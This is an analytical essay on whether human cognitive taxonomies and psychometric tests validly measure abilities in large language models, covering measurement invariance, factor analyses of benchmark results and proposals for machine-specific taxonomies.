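To find the structure within one person, researchers must test that person many times. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* describes the COGITO study, in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did twelve tasks on just over 100 separate days, spread over 197 days on average. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*.

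Weinberger disputes the point about causation, holding that any factor that is a cause must be a cause within each person. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) replies to this view. Even if Weinberger is right, someone would still have to show that the cause exists, and a table of differences between people cannot do that.

The argument means that GPT-5's seven out of ten for reasoning summarises its results on a set of tasks, and is not evidence of a reasoning faculty inside GPT-5 that works at 70% of human strength. This weakens the profile only as a description of GPT-5's cognition, not as a record of what it can do, because whether GPT-5 can continue a number series does not depend on why people differ. The list by Burnell and colleagues is less vulnerable to the argument because it also draws on experiments and patient studies, which can reveal processes within a person,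 although this evidence still comes from humans.

### The same score for different reasons

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that an intelligence or personality test can produce a number for a language model without measuring what it measures in people. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor might display a zero but nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

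The condition they want researchers to check is measurement invariance. If X is a test result, ξ is the ability it should measure, and F is the distribution of possible results, invariance requires:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

Once the evaluator knows the test-taker's ability, knowing whether the test-taker is a person or a machine should not change the expected results. The example below breaks this condition. It uses the simple form of item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

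| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty of the picture questions | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of getting them right | 73% | 12% |
| Difficulty of the word questions | 2 | −1 |
| Chance of getting them right | 27% | 88% |
| Average on a test with equal numbers of both | 50% | 50% |

The person and the model both average 50%, but on a new test with only picture questions the person would get 73% and the model 12%, so the average would not have predicted either result.

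Sühr and colleagues compared people's answers to a personality questionnaire with GPT-4's. One item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%.

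The check is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes how 470 people differ, while the other describes how one model's answers vary when someone repeats the questionnaire 100 times. By Borsboom and colleagues' argument, the two figures could differ even if a person replaced the model. GPT-4's answers to 18 of the 60 items also never varied. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

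Most of the other direct evidence is also about attitudes or personality. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 human questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, so the questionnaires may reflect a common style of answering more than the separate traits they were written to measure.

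These results apply only partly to ability tests, because a model's description of itself as tolerant can differ from its behavior, whereas an ability test requires it to actually solve a new puzzle. The box game that Haznitrama and colleagues used is more relevant, because it seemed to be hard for people and models for different reasons.

Invariance can also fail between two AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model trained further on legal texts might gain five percentage points in law and lose 25 in chemistry. It would answer about 88 more law questions and 76 fewer chemistry questions correctly, so its average would rise, but few people would say it had become more intelligent.

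Defenders of a human standard can reply that a score still records what the system did. That holds for the particular questions asked, but reporting a percentile for "reasoning" makes a broader claim. Aguilera Briones notes that standardised human tests come with a reproducible procedure, but this does not by itself establish that they measure the same thing in a machine. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that psychologists routinely check for such invariance before moving a test from one human group to another. A failure of invariance therefore weakens both uses of a taxonomy. An evaluator can limit the damage to its use as a standard by using several kinds of question for each ability and reporting results for each kind separately.

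### A claim of outright incompatibility

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, concludes that CHC theory is fundamentally incompatible with language models. The study tested models on fluid reasoning, crystallized intelligence, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. It scored each answer twice, first by whether it was identical to the expected answer and then by whether another language model judged that it contained the right idea. Over 1,800 evaluations, the two scores correlated at only 0.175. Reddy takes this as evidence that applying human tests to these models is a category error.

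The scores look faulty, most likely because of a mistake in the scoring program. For crystallized intelligence, every model got 100% by exact match but only 25–62% from the judge. An answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea, so the judge should have given full marks too. The models are also unlikely to have matched every answer word for word. In Reddy's example, a model names Paris as the capital of France in a full sentence and gets zero by exact match.

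The study also contains apparent inconsistencies. The judge's instructions, as printed, assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, though this may be a misprint. The stated number of models is nine, but the list includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice and the results cover eight. Claude 3 Opus receives an IQ of 85 and Gemini 2.5 Flash one of 121, although the judge rated Claude higher on all four abilities.

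Reddy also calculates that the chance of eight models all getting perfect scores on 50 questions was about 1 in 10^120, and presents this as proof that the framework is impossible. The calculation assumes that each model had a 50% chance of getting each question right. If the questions were easy and that chance were 99.9%, all eight would get perfect scores about two-thirds of the time.

The study illustrates that exact matching underrates a model that answers in full sentences, a problem that a more flexible answer key would fix, but it provides no good evidence about whether CHC theory suits language models. The claim that these models have unlimited working memory within their context conflicts with their failures in the box game, where they had a full record of their moves.

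### Skills that no longer come together

Psychologists can use short tests because human abilities occur together in fairly predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to concepts. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule those misunderstandings out. If a model misunderstands in other ways, it can answer the same questions correctly without grasping the concept. The study found high rates of such cases in literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, even in models with strong benchmark results.

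In late 2025, the best models excelled at olympiad-style mathematics but scored close to chance when judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. A teenager that good at mathematics would almost certainly notice if a ball in a video passed through a wall. Evaluators can assume this ability in the teenager, but they have to test for it in a model.

AI models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed results for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, more than g usually does in people.

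Both findings can be true, because a correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. Consider four invented models:

| Model | Competition mathematics | Judging videos (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 52% |
| C | 80% | 53% |
| D | 95% | 54% |

The two columns correlate at 0.99, so a model's mathematics score predicts almost perfectly how well it judges videos compared with other models. Even so, Model D is excellent at one skill and close to guessing at the other. An evaluator can still use one skill to predict another, but has to work out the relationship from models' results, because the relationship found in people would give badly wrong predictions.

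The relationship may also change as developers adopt new training methods. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the main component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group has only four models. With so few, the main component would typically account for about 60% even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the fall is weak evidence about how abilities are organised. Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

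This objection weakens the standard more than the earlier ones do. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing narrow abilities, but each narrow ability still covers far more tasks than anyone can test. An evaluator who cannot assume that a system with one skill also has related skills can instead sample many more tasks. If a system passes every one of 300 tasks chosen at random from a domain, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the rest. Few items in the AGI definition have that many questions, and nobody chose the questions at random from everything people can do.

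### Abilities that people lack

A taxonomy of human abilities also leaves out things that machines can do but people cannot. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of image generation and perception through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They are certain that AI systems will develop more capabilities that do not fit their taxonomy.

This omission does little harm to the standard, which is whether a system matches people, so an extra sense is relevant only if it helps with something people do. It matters more for a description, because a list limited to human abilities can make very different systems look alike. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 have equal scores for textual working memory, so those scores would not help someone find out which system could check a thousand-page contract.

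The omission of nonhuman abilities from a human taxonomy also matters for anyone using a profile to assess risks. A system might fall short of people in several domains and still be dangerous because it can do something no person can, and someone working from a list of human abilities would have no reason to test for that.

### The case for a human standard

The simplest defence of these schemes is that human-level ability is, by definition, measured against what people can do. A system that cannot learn a colleague's name falls short of that standard, even if its memory works on principles that psychologists never studied.

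Burnell and colleagues argue that their taxonomy does not favour any particular design because it concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. They did not set out to give a definitive account of cognition, and they think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines. They also accept that a profile is no substitute for testing a system in the job it will do. A profile also does not cover what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, which they call its propensities.

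This is a good answer to the objections that machines work differently inside or have extra abilities. It doesn't answer the objections about invariance and unsampled skills, because evaluators who ignore mechanisms still have to infer what a system can accomplish from a limited set of tests.

The names of the domains can also lead readers to infer more than the standard covers. Someone told that a system has "human-level reasoning" will probably expect it to notice when an argument in a meeting makes no sense, whether or not anyone tested that. An evaluator who wants only to set a standard could report "solves matrix puzzles as well as 60% of adults", a clumsier but narrower claim.

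### Taxonomies made for machines

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed keeping psychologists' methods for designing tests but writing new tests for AI, because developers could study the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out a solution and write it into a program, much as happened with the ANALOGY program in the 1960s. He also wanted the new tests to measure abilities that help a system acquire new skills, instead of crystallized abilities.

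If an evaluator dropped general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics from the AGI score, GPT-5 would keep 28 of the remaining 70 points. Its score would fall from 57% to 40%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 13%. Chollet's choice to exclude such knowledge suits a test of how well a system learns, but that test would not show whether the system has the knowledge of an educated adult.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start from how models actually differ. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may mean nothing for a model, while some useful dimensions may apply only to models. Their proposal leaves several problems unsolved. Researchers have not agreed whether a model counts as one individual or as a population, since a prompt can make it answer as many different characters. They also don't know what a representative sample of models would be. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500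 models, but many derived from the same few originals. New models may also arrive faster than anyone can calibrate a test for the old ones.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kearns, 2025), shows what a taxonomy based on models might look like. It uses results for 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of shuffled objects. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. A model's score on this factor was moderately related to its number of parameters (R² = 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size.

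The thesis proposes a new model that includes size explicitly. It also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. This version has three main factors instead of one:

| Share of common variance | Tasks most closely linked to the factor |
|---|---|
| 41% | Counting objects, reading tables, working out dates, recommending films |
| 36% | Logical deduction, sarcasm, humour, judging causes |
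| 14% | Ordering events in time, tracking shuffled objects |

These groups differ from the human ones. CHC theory would not normally group counting with film recommendations, or logical deduction with a sense of humour. The groups also appear in order as models get larger, and the third is found mostly in the largest models.

However, the thesis overstates the effect of including size. With rescaled scores and no size variable, the three factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling must have split the dominant factor. The new factors are also still related to size (R² between 0.38 and 0.55).

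A second test measured how well each method predicts results on a task it has not seen. Kearns held out one task at a time, fitted the relationship on the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new statistical model and 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56 and were worse than the new statistical model's on all 19 tasks. Results on other tasks therefore help predict performance in ways that size alone does not, which counts against treating the general factor as little more than a stand-in for size.

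A taxonomy like this could eventually describe language models better than CHC theory does. The current one covers only multiple-choice text questions, and different tasks might produce different groups. The taxonomy also cannot replace a human standard, because a model's position among 4,395 other models does not show whether it can do what an educated adult can.

### How to test a taxonomy on machines

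*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes starting with the human theory and correcting it. A nomological network is the set of relationships that a theory expects between abilities, and between each ability and its tests. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. On their view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the network, much as a chess bishop is defined by the rules for how it moves rather than by its shape.

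Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability it measures exists and causes the differences in test results, which is hard to establish for "reasoning" in a language model. Researchers can trace some narrow behaviours to particular parts of a network, but not yet an ability this broad. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular use of a score. This avoids the need to show that the ability exists but gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

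The proposal has four steps:

1. Write down the network before designing any benchmark. With CHC theory as the starting point, one might expect reasoning to go with working memory and to be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence. Check that the questions represent the task, that independent tests of it agree, and that scores predict practical results.
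3. Combine the tasks into ability scores for many models and see whether the expected relationships appear.
4. If they do not, revise either the tests or the network.

A human theory has an advantage because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. But claims about how abilities relate to each other need careful wording. Larger models do better at almost everything, and in Kearns's data the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after controlling for model size. Most pairs of abilities would probably fail a requirement that they be unrelated. A more informative test would be whether reasoning is more closely related to working memory than to emotional intelligence among models of similar size.

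Freiesleben also treats a model with very high reasoning and very low working memory as a conflict with the theory. One such model is not enough to show a conflict, since a correlation across many test-takers allows for exceptions. When theory and results conflict, Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, because AI researchers are still learning to design good ones. This is sensible for now, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark can never find out that the theory is wrong. It would help to state in advance which results would count against the theory.

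An evaluator could test the taxonomy by comparing it with random groupings of the same tests. They could take many models' results on 50 tests, set five tests aside, and predict the results on those five from the domain scores, then shuffle the tests at random among the domains and predict again. If the CHC domains predicted no better than most of the shuffled ones, they would be convenient headings but would not be useful for describing these models. Giving the same tests to a few hundred people would show whether the domains predict people's results better than models' results, and whether people and models find the same questions hard.

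Experiments on models could provide stronger evidence. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training data, its weights or the wording of a question and observe the effect, and can start each test afresh. Such experiments avoid the main limitation of factor analysis because they show what happens inside one system when something changes. For example, a researcher could train a model on new card-sorting games and retest it in every domain. If on-the-spot reasoning is a real unit in that model, its deduction and induction should improve more than its vocabulary or its recall of history. If only card sorting improved, the researcher would have reason to doubt that the domain describes the model, although card sorting could stay in the standard because people can do it.
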